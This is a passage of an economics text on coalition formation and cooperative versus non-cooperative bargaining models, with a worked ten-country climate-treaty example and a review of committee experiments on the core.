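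The players must also be patient. If δ were 0.2 in the market with six firms, a proposer could get the other five to join the full cartel for 3.6 each and keep 18, which is more than the 16 it could earn alone. The others would accept because, after discounting for the delay, a firm that refused and became the next proposer would gain nothing. The full cartel's average worth per firm would still be 6, so the algorithm would wrongly predict that the first firm stands alone.

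A tie can also change the prediction. If one of five firms leaves, the other four get 4 each whether they collude or separate. The firm that left earns 16 if they collude but 4 if they separate, which is less than its 7.2 share of the full cartel, so it would not leave if they were going to separate. Bloch's model allows both outcomes because its players do not discount. In Ray and Vohra's model, even slight discounting breaks the tie, because a proposer who keeps the four together gets 16/(1 + 3δ), which is more than 4 whenever δ is less than 1. This is why their algorithm chooses the largest coalition when averages are equal.

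Finally, agreements must be permanent, including a player's decision to stand alone. *Multilateral Negotiations and Formation of Coalitions* contains a model in which renegotiation leads to an efficient outcome despite externalities, provided the grand coalition is efficient.

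## Checking how far the prediction depends on the bargaining rules

A modeller who writes down a bargaining game does not have to assume how outsiders react to a departure, but has to specify who proposes, what follows a refusal and how long agreements last. The main objection to non-cooperative models is that they replace assumptions about coalitions with assumptions about procedure. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989) concede in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* that negotiators rarely follow procedures as definite as the ones in these models. Predictions often change with procedural details, which Ray and Vohra call an "uncomfortably familiar feature" of bargaining models. A modeller can test how serious the problem is by changing one rule at a time.

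### Changing who proposes

In the majority game, any two of the three players can take the whole unit. The core is empty, but a bargaining model with stationary strategies gives a definite prediction once the modeller chooses a rule for selecting proposers.

If the player who refuses an offer makes the next one, refusing is worth δ times the proposer's share, where δ is the discount factor. The proposer and one partner therefore divide the unit as in Rubinstein's two-player model. The proposer gets 1/(1 + δ), which approaches ½ as δ approaches 1, and the third player gets nothing.

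Now suppose that the proposer is drawn at random in every round, whatever happened before. Let w be a player's expected payoff before the draw. An invited player who refuses can expect w one round later, so the proposer offers δw and keeps 1 − δw. Each player proposes with probability ⅓. If proposers choose their partners at random, each player also receives an invitation with probability ⅓ and is left out with probability ⅓. Therefore

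w = ⅓(1 − δw) + ⅓δw = ⅓.

The proposer offers δ/3 and keeps 1 − δ/3. When δ is 0.9, the shares are 0.7 and 0.3, and as δ approaches 1 they approach ⅔ and ⅓. Refusing is riskier under this rule because someone else may propose next and leave out the player who refused.

Ray and Vohra treat both rules as cases of a more general one, in which the player who refuses proposes next with probability μ and the others have equal chances of proposing otherwise. Let m be the least that an invited player will accept. If δ is close to 1 and proposers still choose partners at random,

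m = μ(1 − m) + (1 − μ) × ½m, so m = 2μ/(1 + 3μ).

| Chance that the player who refuses proposes next | Proposer's share | Partner's share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| ½ | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| ⅓ (random draw) | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 1/10 | 0.85 | 0.15 |

If all three players had to agree, μ would hardly matter. Ray and Vohra show that very patient players then divide the unit almost equally for any positive μ, because the others cannot go ahead without a player who refuses.

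The rule changes the shares in the majority game, but a pair forms in every row. If all three players could obtain 1.2 together, a pair still forms under both standard rules, even though this wastes 0.2.

Giving the proposer more power can change which coalition forms. In another of Ray and Vohra's examples, a randomly chosen ringleader picks a coalition, divides a fraction k of its worth equally among all its members, including the ringleader, and keeps the rest. The grand coalition of three players is worth 1.2 and a pair is worth 1. If k = 1, the ringleader gets 0.5 from a pair and only 0.4 from the grand coalition. If k = 0, the ringleader gets 1 from a pair and 1.2 from the grand coalition. The grand coalition forms if k is below ⅔.

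In Xue and Zhang's model, players bid for the change they want instead of waiting for a turn to propose, and the change with the highest total bid takes place. Ray and Vohra report that this game has at least one efficient stationary equilibrium, even with externalities and permanent agreements. The inefficiency in the market with six firms therefore depends partly on the assumption that individuals take turns proposing.

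### Letting strategies depend on the past

These predictions all assume stationary strategies. Herrero and Shaked showed that without this assumption, three patient players who must all agree can end up with any division.

If the players take turns to propose and use stationary strategies, then in the only equilibrium they divide the unit in the proportions 1 : δ : δ², in the order they propose. When δ is 0.9, the shares are 0.37, 0.33 and 0.30. But Binmore and colleagues consider stationarity hard to justify in their two-player model, because it restricts what players believe as well as what they do. If a player who was expected to offer an equal split has demanded 60% in every round so far, then under stationarity their opponent still expects an equal split in the next round.

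Even with two players, whether the equilibrium is unique depends on how finely they can divide the money. If they can divide a dollar only into whole cents and δ is above 0.99, any division can be an equilibrium. Binmore and colleagues do not think this makes Rubinstein's result useless, because they judge that bargainers usually distinguish amounts of money more finely than they distinguish the loss from a short delay.

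Abreu and Manea (2025), in *Bargaining Foundations for the Outside Option Principle*, measure how much the prediction depends on stationarity in a market with one seller and two buyers. In each round the seller chooses a buyer to negotiate with, and either the seller or that buyer, picked at random, proposes a price. Suppose one buyer values the item at 10 and the other at 8. With stationary strategies and very patient players, the high-value buyer gets the item at a price close to 8. Competition from the other buyer raises the price above the 5 that the seller would get from an equal split.

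If strategies can depend on the past, the price can be anything from 5 to 10. Low prices arise when everyone expects the seller to return to the same buyer after talks fail, so the buyers barely compete. High prices arise when the high-value buyer expects that, if it refuses an offer, the seller will leave and negotiate fruitlessly with the other buyer. The seller continues those talks despite the delay because returning early would lead to a less profitable equilibrium.

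The core of this market contains only prices between 8 and 10. At a price of 6, the seller and the low-value buyer could both gain by trading at 7. They do not make this trade in the low-price equilibrium, because the low-value buyer would refuse 7, expecting the seller to come back and accept about 6. The core assumes that a coalition with something to gain can form, but in this equilibrium the players' expectations prevent it.

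The range of equilibria also depends on how the seller meets buyers. If the market matches the seller with a buyer at random in each round, the seller's payoff cannot fall below 6.5, and Abreu and Manea construct an equilibrium in which the payoff is about 7.64. If the low-value buyer would pay at most 4, random matching gives a price of 5 in every equilibrium, while a seller who chooses between buyers could still get anything from 5 to 10.

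Abreu and Manea also find that the standard prediction doesn't require full stationarity. Two weaker conditions together bring the price back to 8. A failed negotiation with a buyer must not greatly increase that buyer's chance of trading relative to the other buyer's, and the seller must not approach a buyer hoping that talks will fail. For a particular market, it is easier to judge whether these conditions are reasonable than to judge stationarity as a whole.

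Stationarity may not give a unique answer in every game either. *Multiplicity and Uniqueness of Stationary Expected Payoffs in Coalitional Bargaining* (2026) studies this question for games in which each player has a fixed chance of proposing and a proposer can pass.

### Changing how long agreements last

Ray and Vohra compare permanent, renegotiable and temporary agreements using three people who can provide a public good.

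| Coalition structure | Payoffs | Total |
|---|---|---|
| All three together | 12 each | 36 |
| One alone, two together | 16 for the lone player, 7 for each of the others | 30 |
| All three alone | 6 each | 18 |

If agreements are permanent, the first player to act stands alone. The other two get 7 each if they stay together and 6 each if they separate, so they stay together. The lone player then gets 16, and the total remains 30.

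Under renegotiable agreements, a coalition can change its agreement if all the affected members consent. The abandoned pair can now dissolve, accept 6 each for one period, and then agree with the third player on 12 each. Nobody can leave this new agreement without the others' consent, so it lasts. Each member of the pair prefers this plan to 7 for ever whenever δ is above ⅙. A player who foresees this has no reason to stand alone.

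The result changes if the lone player can commit for long enough to discourage the pair from dissolving. The pair then has to pay the lone player to return. If payments are possible, the lone player will want at least 16 of the 36 and the pair at least 14, which leaves 6 to bargain over. The final agreement is efficient but favours whoever committed first, and the players lose 6 in every period before they reach it.

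Temporary agreements expire after one period. A player who leaves the grand coalition gets 16 once, then 6 when the other two separate, and then 12 again when all three reunite. Staying is better if

12 + 12δ > 16 + 6δ,

which means that δ must exceed ⅔. Patient players therefore stay together. This calculation assumes that when all three are alone, they have the first chance to act as a group.

If the lone player's payoff is 19 instead of 16, leaving is profitable for every δ below 1. The players then cycle from all being together, to one standing alone, to all being separate. Each gets 9.67 per period on average, for a total of 29. Permanent agreements would leave one player outside for good, but the total would be 33. So making agreements easier to escape reduces the total payoff in this case.

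Renegotiation does not always lead to efficiency either. In another of Ray and Vohra's examples, player 1 is a bad partner. A partnership between player 1 and either of the others gives each member 5, while a partnership between players 2 and 3 gives each member 10. When two players form a partnership, the third gets 0. If all three stand alone, each gets 6.

Suppose players 1 and 2 are already partners. All three players would gain if the partnership dissolved and everyone stayed alone. But players 2 and 3 would then form their own partnership, leaving player 1 with nothing, so a patient player 1 refuses to dissolve it. Player 1 will agree if players 2 and 3 can pay enough in advance to compensate for the loss.

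Such payments can also create inefficiency. Gomes and Jehiel studied a game in which every partnership is bad. For example, each player might get 6 if all three stay alone, but if two form a pair, they get 5 each and the outsider gets 0. Without payments, the players end up alone, but with payments, two players can form a partnership so that the third will pay them to dissolve it, and the players do this repeatedly. When proposers are drawn at random, every stationary equilibrium is inefficient, whatever the starting point.

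Externalities cause these failures, and renegotiation works much better without them. In the game where a pair can obtain 1 and all three players together can obtain 1.2, two players first form a pair and then admit the third. They can do so safely because their existing agreement protects the 1 they already have.

Hyndman and Ray proved a more general result for characteristic functions. If there are finitely many possible outcomes and players do not randomise, renegotiation eventually leads to an efficient outcome, even when strategies depend on the past. The proof assumes that players prefer others to be better off when their own payoff is unaffected. The intermediate agreements may still be inefficient, so players can lose some payoff before they reach the efficient outcome.

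### Results that hold under many rules

One can answer the objection by proving that a prediction holds for a whole class of bargaining rules. Ray and Vohra do this for their algorithm, which finds the coalition structure when all players are alike. They assume that no two coalition sizes give the same average worth, and that average worth never rises from one coalition the algorithm forms to the next. If players are patient and μ is above ½, some equilibrium then produces the algorithm's coalition structure. Ray extends the result to any positive μ if a player who refuses a proposal can also leave immediately to stand alone, and if average worth strictly falls at each step.

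The market with six identical firms shows why the right to leave immediately matters. The algorithm predicts that one firm stands alone and earns 16 while the other five form a cartel and earn 3.2 each. To form the full cartel instead, a proposer would have to pay each of the other five what refusing is worth. A firm that refuses can stand alone if it proposes next, and otherwise another firm will do so first. When firms are very patient, refusing is therefore worth

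16μ + 3.2(1 − μ).

The full cartel earns 36, so the proposer keeps more than 16 only if each of the other firms accepts less than 4, which requires μ to be below 1/16. Under a random draw μ is 1/6, so the prediction that one firm stands alone still holds. It would fail if a firm that refused had almost no chance of proposing next, unless that firm could leave at once and claim the 16 for itself.

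Ray and Vohra also prove a necessary condition for the grand coalition that applies to every positive μ. Suppose there are no externalities and agreements are permanent. If patient players with stationary strategies always form the grand coalition immediately, whoever proposes first, then no smaller coalition has a higher worth per member than the grand coalition. Kahan and Rapoport's game fails this condition. Players A and B can obtain 90 together, or 45 each, while all three can obtain 120, or 40 each. The game has a core agreement, but no rule in this class leads every proposer to invite all three players.

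### One model for blocking and bargaining

Ray and Vohra also place the two approaches inside a single dynamic model, which starts from a state that records the current coalitions and payoffs. In each period, a protocol selects an active coalition and a set of potential partners. The active coalition can keep the current state or move to a new one with the consent of any partners it needs. Players receive payoffs in every period and discount the future.

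An equilibrium has to meet two conditions after every history. First, no member of the active coalition prefers to leave the state unchanged, and no partner prefers to refuse. Second, there is no other acceptable move that every member of the active coalition prefers.

In the blocking approach, the active coalition can contain several players but never asks for partners. In the bargaining approach, it is always a single player, who needs the partners' consent. The general model also allows cases in between, such as an existing group that invites others to join, which Ray and Vohra say nobody has explored.

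They prove that a bargaining equilibrium is also an equilibrium of the dynamic model if proposers always make acceptable offers and indifferent responders do what the proposer prefers. For the blocking approach, they show that the dynamic model reproduces the core under the following conditions. There are no externalities, and the game is superadditive. Any part of an existing coalition can break away, but players from different coalitions cannot join up. Each group gets at most one chance to move from a given state, and it moves only if all its members strictly gain.

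Under these conditions, plus a technical one that holds automatically with transferable utility, the process stops exactly at the outcomes in which no group within an existing coalition can gain by leaving. If a group can gain, it contains a group that can make a gain none of its own members will later undo, so the process continues. If no group can gain immediately, none can gain by leaving and waiting, because superadditivity ensures that a departing group could have obtained at once whatever its members would receive on average over later periods.

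This result holds for any order in which the protocol selects the groups, so it answers the objection for these games. But it shows only where the process can stop. In the majority game, a pair can stop at any division of the unit that gives neither member a negative amount, because each would get 0 alone. Predicting a particular split, such as one half each or two thirds to one third, still requires a rule for proposals.

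Ray and Vohra obtain a similar match with their equilibrium binding agreements in symmetric games with positive externalities, provided that players are patient and there are no ties in average worth. They do not prove that the general model always has an equilibrium. The modeller still has to specify the protocol, as the public-goods example with temporary agreements shows.

### The Nash program

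Nash proposed treating the steps of a negotiation as moves in a non-cooperative game, and this idea grew into the Nash program. Binmore and colleagues describe the program's aim as classifying the settings in which people negotiate and finding a suitable cooperative solution for each. If the game captures the important features of a setting, a suitable solution should be an equilibrium outcome of that game.

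The program can show how to apply a solution as well as when to apply it. Suppose a worker and a firm can produce 100 together. Apart, the worker could earn 30 elsewhere and the firm would get nothing. Economists often apply the Nash bargaining solution with these outside payoffs as the starting point, which gives the worker 30 plus half of the remaining 70, or 65.

Binmore and colleagues report a different result when the two sides make alternating offers and either can leave after refusing one. If both are patient, the worker gets about 50, because a threat to leave for 30 is not credible. If the worker could earn 60 elsewhere, they would get 60, compared with 80 under the usual calculation. The outside job affects the result only if it pays more than the worker would get by bargaining without it.

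But this answer depends on when the players can leave. Shaked found several equilibria when a player can leave after the other side refuses an offer, as when someone makes a final offer by telephone and hangs up. The other side believes the threat to leave in only some of these equilibria.

Several games in the program lead to the core. Serrano explains that a game with a fixed order of moves would usually favour whoever moves first, whereas the core often contains divisions that favour different players. Perry and Reny therefore let any player speak at any time. A player proposes a coalition and a division of its worth, and if all the members accept, they leave. If the game and every smaller game within it have non-empty cores, a class of stationary equilibria produces exactly the core. Nobody gains by rejecting a core division, but under any other division the members of some coalition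 have a reason to propose leaving.

Moldovanu and Winter keep a fixed order but consider only equilibria that do not depend on it. Serrano's own game has a randomly chosen broker, who announces a price for what each player contributes. The prices must add up to the grand coalition's worth. The other players can either sell to the broker or buy what they want from the broker at the same prices. The broker always chooses the core division that gives the broker the most. For example, suppose there are three players, and one alone can obtain 2, any pair 6, and all three 12. The broker keeps 6 and pays the other two a total of 6, with at least 2 for each. If the broker offered them less than 6 in total, they could do better as a pair.

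Other games lead to the Shapley value. In Hart and Mas-Colell's game, a randomly chosen player must make an offer to everyone still present. If anyone refuses, the same players bargain again with probability δ, which here doesn't measure patience. Otherwise, the proposer leaves with nothing and the rest continue.

In the majority game, each player expects ⅓ before the draw. If the proposer has to leave, the other two can still take the whole unit and expect ½ each. When δ is 0.9, the proposer therefore has to offer each of them

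0.9 × ⅓ + 0.1 × ½ = 0.35,

and keeps 0.30. As δ approaches 1, everyone gets ⅓, which is the Shapley value. The same voting game thus leads to an equal split between two players, a split of two thirds to one third, or an equal split among all three, depending on the rules.

Ray and Vohra object that Hart and Mas-Colell designed their rules to produce a particular solution, not to match observed negotiations. The rules bar a proposer from inviting a smaller coalition, so the game cannot show which coalitions would form. Finding a game that leads to a solution therefore shows that the solution is consistent with individual self-interest under some rules. Using the solution to predict a real negotiation requires separate evidence that the negotiators face similar rules.

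*Does the grand coalition form?* (2026) sets conditions on how binding agreements change over time, then uses a bargaining game to check whether any plausible negotiation would satisfy them. The game is meant to justify these assumptions about behaviour, rather than a final division. In its protocol, a refusal leads to a short delay and a new random draw, and the player who refused gets no special right to propose. A player deciding whether to accept therefore compares the offer with the value of reopening the talks. The usual rule, which lets the player who refuses propose next, would give players a different reason to refuse.

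Serrano surveyed the Nash program after its first fifty years. Serrano (2020) returns to it in *Sixty-seven years of the Nash program* and argues that it should not be retired yet.

### The case for keeping cooperative models

Serrano warns that non-cooperative predictions can be very sensitive to procedural details, which cooperative models leave out. A modeller often knows roughly what each group could achieve but not who will speak first or whether a refusal will end the talks. A characteristic function can be built from what the modeller does know. It gives a less precise prediction of the division, but a precise prediction derived from an invented procedure may be no more accurate.

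Binmore and colleagues argue that even a good model of the negotiation may be too cumbersome to use inside a larger model, such as one of wages across an economy. The modeller then needs a simple formula that turns the facts of each case into an outcome, and cooperative theory supplies one. Non-cooperative theory can help the modeller choose the formula, as in the example of the worker and the firm.

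Chan (2024), in *Implementations of Cooperative Games Under Non-Cooperative Solution Concepts*, adds that once a modeller has calculated each coalition's worth, comparing several solutions takes less computation than comparing bargaining procedures, because each procedure requires solving a new game. Chan also warns that a game that produces a cooperative solution may require stronger assumptions about the order of moves, or about whether coalitions can break up, than the situation justifies.

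If the game between coalitions has several equilibria, a coalition may have no single worth, which is a problem for a model that starts with worths. Chan notes that a modeller can sometimes avoid this problem by working directly with the underlying game, because the coalitions whose worth is unclear may have no reason to form.

Chan also proves that a large class of partition functions is consistent with non-cooperative play. If merging always strictly raises the total worth of the coalitions that merge, there is a game with individual strategies whose Nash equilibria between coalitions give exactly the worths in the partition function. This condition is not necessary, because the three-firm market comes from such a game even though two firms earn less after merging than they did apart.

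Chan points out that some cooperative solutions remain useful standards of stability or fairness even when no bargaining game leads to them directly. The core of the majority game, for instance, is empty, so some pair could gain by overturning any division the players reach. If a bargaining model still predicts a lasting division, the modeller can look for the rule that stops that pair. When two players split the unit equally, the rule is that their agreement is permanent, and when all three get ⅓ in Hart and Mas-Colell's game, the rule is that nobody may make an offer to only one other player.

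## Working through a case: a climate treaty among ten countries

No world government exists to make a country sign a climate treaty, and nobody can be sure how the other countries would respond if one walked out. A modeller therefore has to assume how they would react without knowing what procedure would follow the withdrawal. A small example shows how much the results depend on that assumption.

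Ten identical countries can each cut emissions. Each unit that any country cuts adds 1 to every country's payoff, and cutting z units reduces a country's own payoff by z²/2. *Coalitional Power and Public Goods* (Ray and Vohra, 2001) uses these payoffs in a simple model of pollution control.

### What each country gains

If total cuts are Z, a country that cuts z gets a payoff of Z − z²/2. A country acting alone considers only its own benefit, so it maximises z − z²/2 and cuts 1. Each member of a treaty with s countries considers the benefit to all members, so it maximises s × z − z²/2 and cuts s. These choices do not depend on what outsiders do, because an extra unit is worth the same however much others have cut.

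With no treaty, total cuts are 10 and each country gets 10 − ½ = 9.5. If all ten cooperate, each cuts 10, total cuts are 100, and each gets 100 − 50 = 50.

Suppose for now that there can be only one treaty, and that countries outside it act alone. Total cuts are then s² + 10 − s, which gives

a member: s²/2 + 10 − s,

an outsider: s² + 10 − s − ½.

| Members | Total cuts | Payoff of each member | Payoff of each outsider |
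|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | none | 9.5 |
| 2 | 12 | 10 | 11.5 |
| 3 | 16 | 11.5 | 15.5 |
| 4 | 22 | 14 | 21.5 |
| 5 | 30 | 17.5 | 29.5 |
| 8 | 66 | 34 | 65.5 |
| 9 | 82 | 41.5 | 81.5 |
| 10 | 100 | 50 | none |

A larger treaty is better for everyone, but an outsider always does better than a member.

### Two reactions to a departure

Suppose the full treaty collapses when one country leaves, as under the gamma assumption. A country that leaves alone gets 9.5 instead of 50, so it is better off staying. Groups cannot gain by leaving either, since the most their members can get is 41.5 each, when nine leave together. An equal split is therefore in the gamma core. If countries can pay one another, the core also includes some very unequal splits, in which one country gets as little as 9.5 or as much as 126.5.

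Now suppose the other nine countries keep cooperating, as under delta. They each cut 9 instead of 10, because they no longer count the leaver's benefit. The leaver cuts 1 and gets 81.5, so it leaves. Giving all ten countries that much would take 815, but the full treaty produces only 500, so the delta core is empty.

Each of the nine would get 41.5 by carrying on and 9.5 by separating, so each would lose 32 if the treaty collapsed. That seems to favour delta, but a treaty of nine has the same weakness as a treaty of ten, because any member could leave and get 65.5 if the other eight carried on.

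### The largest treaty that no member wants to leave

In the early 1990s, Carlo Carraro and Domenico Siniscalco, and separately Scott Barrett, adapted a stability test from models of cartels. A treaty is internally stable if no member gains by leaving, and externally stable if no outsider gains by joining. The test assumes that the remaining members keep cooperating after a departure.

In the example, a member of a treaty with s countries stays if

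s²/2 + 10 − s ≥ (s − 1)² + 10 − (s − 1) − ½,

which simplifies to

(s − 1)(s − 3) ≤ 0.

No treaty with more than three members is stable. In a treaty of three, each member gets 11.5 and each outsider gets 15.5. An outsider that joined would get 14, so none joins. Harstad (2024), in *On International Cooperation*, points out that the third member is indifferent, because it would also get 11.5 by leaving the other two. A treaty of two is therefore also stable, and three is only the largest stable size.

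The number of countries appears on both sides of the inequality and cancels out. Harstad shows that the benefit of a cut and the scale of its cost also cancel out. A three-country treaty adds 6 units to what countries would cut anyway, which raises the total from 10 to 16 with ten countries and from 200 to 206 with two hundred. Under full cooperation, the total would be 100 with ten countries and 40,000 with two hundred.

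Barrett (1994) also found that treaties without an outside enforcer can do little when many countries share a resource. But the number three depends on the form of the costs. In *A Theory of International Cooperation*, Barrett (1998) studied a prisoner's dilemma with many players and linear payoffs. In that model, three countries can be too many for some problems, and 200 can be few enough for others.

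The earlier contribution game, where three players gain by paying together but two do not, shows why. If one of the three leaves, the other two stop paying, and the leaver loses 0.2. If each payment gave every player 0.006 instead of 0.4, the smallest worthwhile group would have 167 members, and it would be stable for the same reason. The threat to stop cooperating when a member leaves is credible if the treaty is only just worth having. It is harder to believe in the ten-country example, because the nine remaining countries still gain a great deal from cooperating.

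The limit of three applies to each treaty, so more than three countries can cooperate if, as Harstad notes they could, several small treaties exist side by side. Three treaties of three countries each would give every member 23.5 and the one remaining country 27.5, and no country could gain by leaving, joining or switching treaties.

### The case for the gamma core

Chander and Tulkens (1994), in *The Core of an Economy With Multilateral Environmental Externalities*, looked for an efficient policy on cross-border pollution that no group of countries could improve on by leaving. They proved that such a policy exists if the remaining countries act separately when a group leaves.

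Chander and Tulkens's policy includes payments between countries. Each country receives compensation for the cost of its cuts, then pays a share of everyone's total cost in proportion to the harm that an extra unit of pollution does to it. These amounts cancel out among ten identical countries, so the payments matter only when countries differ. Suppose an upstream country can cut pollution by z units at a cost of z²/2, and each unit cut is worth 10 to its downstream neighbour. The efficient cut is 10 units, which costs 50 and is worth 100. Any payment from 50 to 100 is in the core, and their formula gives 50, so the downstream country keeps the whole gain. A country could reduce its bill by understating the harm it suffers, a weakness they acknowledge.

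Chander and Tulkens (2006), in *Cooperation, Stability and Self-Enforcement in International Environmental Agreements*, criticise the internal and external stability test for assuming that the remaining members tolerate a free rider and even adjust their policy to suit it. They accept that this may be sensible if the leaver is unimportant, but argue that if it has large cuts to make or would pay much of the cost, the others do better to threaten to split up. They also object that models with identical countries reduce a treaty to its number of signatories and leave out the payments that could hold it together.

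Barrett's objection, as they report it, is that the threat to split up is not credible. They reply that farsighted countries would carry it out because the collapse would be temporary. In the example, suppose payoffs arrive every year, and the nine abandoned countries can either carry on for ever or separate for one year and then restore the full treaty. Separating is better for them if

9.5 + 50δ/(1 − δ) > 41.5/(1 − δ),

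which requires a discount factor δ above 0.79. Patient countries could therefore prefer a collapse, but only if they are confident that all ten will sign afterwards. Each country would still rather be the one that stays out while the other nine sign.

The term "self-enforcing" is also confusing because it can refer to joining a treaty or to complying with one. A member of the full treaty that secretly cut only 1 would get 90.5 for a year while the others still cut 10. If the breach ended cooperation permanently, it would get 9.5 in every later year. Complying is better when δ is at least ½, the same threshold that Harstad derives for a treaty of any size. But the others would want to resume cooperation after the breach. In one of his 1994 models, Barrett allowed only punishments that would survive renegotiation, and again found that treaties among many countries achieve little.

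### Letting the reaction follow from the model

Instead of fixing the reaction in advance, several models derive it from what the remaining countries would want.

| What countries can do | Resulting groups | Payoffs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave a treaty, expecting the rest to carry on | 3 together, 7 alone | 11.5 and 15.5 | 143 |
| Leave in turn, with no return | 8 together, 2 alone | 34 and 65.5 | 403 |
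| Form permanent coalitions in sequence | 8 together, 2 together | 36 and 66 | 420 |
| Separate and merge again freely | All 10 together | 50 | 500 |

In the second row, a country considers who would leave after it. A member of a five-country treaty could gain by leaving if the other four stayed together. But one of those four would leave too, since it would get 15.5 outside a treaty of three and only 14 inside a treaty of four. The first leaver would also get 15.5, less than the 17.5 it had, so the treaty of five holds. Harstad reports that the next stable sizes are 8, 13 and 20. A treaty of ten is not stable because if one country left, a second would follow and the remaining eight would stay together. The first leaver would get 65.5, so it leaves.

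The third row comes from Ray and Vohra's bargaining model, in which outsiders can form a coalition of their own. Two countries form a pair first, knowing that the other eight will then stay together. Ray and Vohra prove that with these costs, any number of countries will obtain more than a third of the highest possible total. The three-country treaty produces 29% of that total when there are ten countries and about 1% when there are two hundred.

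The eight could later offer the pair 70 each to join a full treaty, leaving 45 for each of the eight. As with the six firms, no such offer could work before the pair had committed to staying out. Ray and Vohra describe a milder form of commitment, in which a country declares before an international court that it will sign only if it gets more than it would outside. The final treaty would then be efficient but would favour whichever country declared first.

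The last row refers to Chander's (2003) defence of the gamma core in *The Gamma-Core and Coalition Formation*, which assumes that farsighted coalitions can merge and break apart freely. Chander's later result on equal shares and farsighted stable sets also applies here, because the countries are alike, members of larger coalitions get less than members of smaller ones, and full cooperation produces the highest total payoff.

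He also described a non-cooperative game that can produce this result. All countries start alone, and each announces whether it wants to stay alone or join others. If they all end up alone, they choose again, so the nine can refuse to form a smaller treaty to get another chance at the full one. The game answers the objection that collapse is irrational, but it relies on a rule that talks reopen after a complete breakdown.

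Harstad describes another approach, which he developed with Marco Battaglini, where the remaining members also choose how long their treaty lasts. If a country stays out, they may sign a short treaty in the hope that it will join next time. But a short treaty discourages investment in clean technology, because a country that has already invested can expect the others to demand deeper cuts from it in the next talks. The outsider suffers from the lower investment too, which gives it a reason to join. Let χ be the cost of clean technology relative to the cost of using less energy. When χ is greater than δ, a member prefers to stay if the treaty has no more than

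3 + 2δ/(χ − δ)

members. With δ at 0.9 and χ at 1.1, the limit is twelve, and the remaining members would indeed choose a short treaty after a departure. All ten countries could then sign. If clean technology is very expensive, the limit falls back to three.

### What happened when countries withdrew

Actual climate treaties have had many more than three members. Harstad counts 37 countries that committed to cuts under the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, and 195 signatories to the Paris Agreement of 2015. But the Paris pledges are not legally binding, and each country sets its own. In the example, all ten countries could sign a treaty that required each to cut 1 unit, and they would still get only 9.5 each. The prediction of small treaties is about countries that cut more than they would alone, so a long list of members is weak evidence against it.

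Canada withdrew from the Kyoto Protocol in 2011, during the first commitment period, because it found compliance costly. The protocol did not collapse completely, and a second commitment period ran from 2013 to 2020. But this does not show whether the remaining members cut emissions as much as they would have if Canada had stayed. Canada had already accepted a target, so its case is as much about compliance as participation.

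The United States left the Paris Agreement on 27 January 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026). It is also due to leave the underlying United Nations climate convention on 27 February 2027. Only members of the convention can join the Paris Agreement, so this second departure would make it harder to rejoin the agreement.

Other countries have kept negotiating. *The U.S. Quit Global Climate Talks* (Gelles and Friedman, 2026) reports 197 nations represented at the November 2026 climate summit in Turkey, with the United States absent for the second year running. This figure is for attendance at the summit, not membership of the Paris Agreement. In June, China's environment minister said that the absence of individual countries would not stop or slow the process (AsiaOne, *Climate fight will not stall because certain countries drop out,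 China says*, 2026).

After the United States turned away, other countries, led by China, built renewable energy and made new climate commitments, according to *2025* (Sadasivam, 2025). *U.S. Is an Outlier Among Rich Nations in Slowing Climate Progress* (Harlan, 2026) reports a United Nations finding that emissions across the G20 group of large economies slowed in 2025, with the United States the major exception. Even so, projected warming rose by 0.3°C in a year, to 2.6°C, assuming other countries keep their pledges.

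These events count against the idea that a treaty falls apart as soon as a member leaves. The American case is especially relevant because Chander and Tulkens expected the threat of collapse to be strongest when an important member left, and the United States has emitted more greenhouse gas over time than any other country. However, the remaining members may be carrying on because they expect it to return. One member of Congress at the summit predicted that the country could resume a leading role under a Democratic administration from 2029. Under the delta assumption, the remaining members accept the absence as permanent, which differs from waiting for a former member to return.

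The events do not confirm delta either. In the example, delta implies that the nine remaining countries reduce their cuts from 10 to 9. To check this for the Paris Agreement, we would need to know what each country would have done if the United States had stayed. Falling emissions are not enough evidence, since cheaper renewable energy could reduce them with or without a treaty. If the pledges only describe what countries would do anyway, emissions will be the same whether the treaty continues or collapses.

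Withdrawals are also a biased sample. When fear of collapse keeps a country in a treaty, nobody observes the reaction it feared. The countries that do leave may care less about the treaty's benefits. Suppose one of the ten countries gained nothing from emission cuts. The best joint policy would then have each country cut 9, at a cost of 40.5 each. Without compensation, the indifferent country would lose 40.5 by taking part and get 0 by staying out, whether or not the others carried on, so we could not infer from its departure how it expected them to react.

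## Comparing the predictions with laboratory experiments

In a laboratory, the experimenter sets the payoffs in advance and pays people according to the agreement they reach. Researchers can then calculate which groups could gain by abandoning an agreement and see whether they do. This is harder with real treaties, because when a country leaves one, nobody can observe what it would have gained by staying.

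### Committees with and without a core

In *Committee Decisions under Majority Rule* (1978), Fiorina and Plott paid 65 committees of five people to choose a point on a blackboard. Palfrey (2014) describes the procedure in *Experiments in Political Economy*. Each member had an ideal point and earned less the further the committee's choice was from it. Members discussed proposals face to face, with limits on discussion in some committees. Any member could propose a new point, which replaced the current one if a majority voted for it. The meeting ended when a majority voted to adjourn.

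In fifty committees, the core was a single point. In the simplest design, this was one member's ideal point, and the other four members formed two pairs, each with ideal points on opposite sides of it. Any move away from the core could bring at most one member of each pair closer to their ideal, so no majority would gain. Only 10 of the 50 committees chose exactly the core point, but most choices lay close to it, and the core predicted them better than 15 rival theories did.

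For the other 15 committees, Fiorina and Plott moved the central member's ideal point slightly, which left the core empty. These committees' choices still clustered in much the same way, although many theorists believed that a committee without a core could end up anywhere. An empty core therefore did not produce the strong instability that Serrano associates with it, at least when a small change in preferences would have restored the core.

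The core also correctly predicted the effect of a change in the rules. Kormendi and Plott let one member block proposals, which extends the core from a point to a line running from the old core to that member's ideal point. The committees' choices moved to this line. Plott later reproduced the original result with committees of 23 to 45 people.

Other experiments were less favourable to the core. Eavey and Miller gave three-person committees a choice that included the core and a different option that paid everyone reasonably well. Eight of ten committees chose the fair option and two chose the core. McKelvey and Ordeshook's *Experiments on the Core* (1981) also found that a core's existence does not by itself determine what a committee chooses. In their earlier vote-trading experiments, the core correctly predicted the outcome less than half the time.

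Salant and Goodstein explained the results without appealing to fairness. They assumed that people support an objection only if it would raise their payoff by more than a minimum amount. They estimated this minimum from their own experiment and applied it to earlier ones. Under this assumption, only the core and the fair option were stable in Eavey and Miller's committees. The assumption also explains why Fiorina and Plott's committees made more scattered choices when the stakes were low. A modeller who uses the core should therefore check how much each member of a blocking coalition would gain, because a coalition may not block for a few cents.

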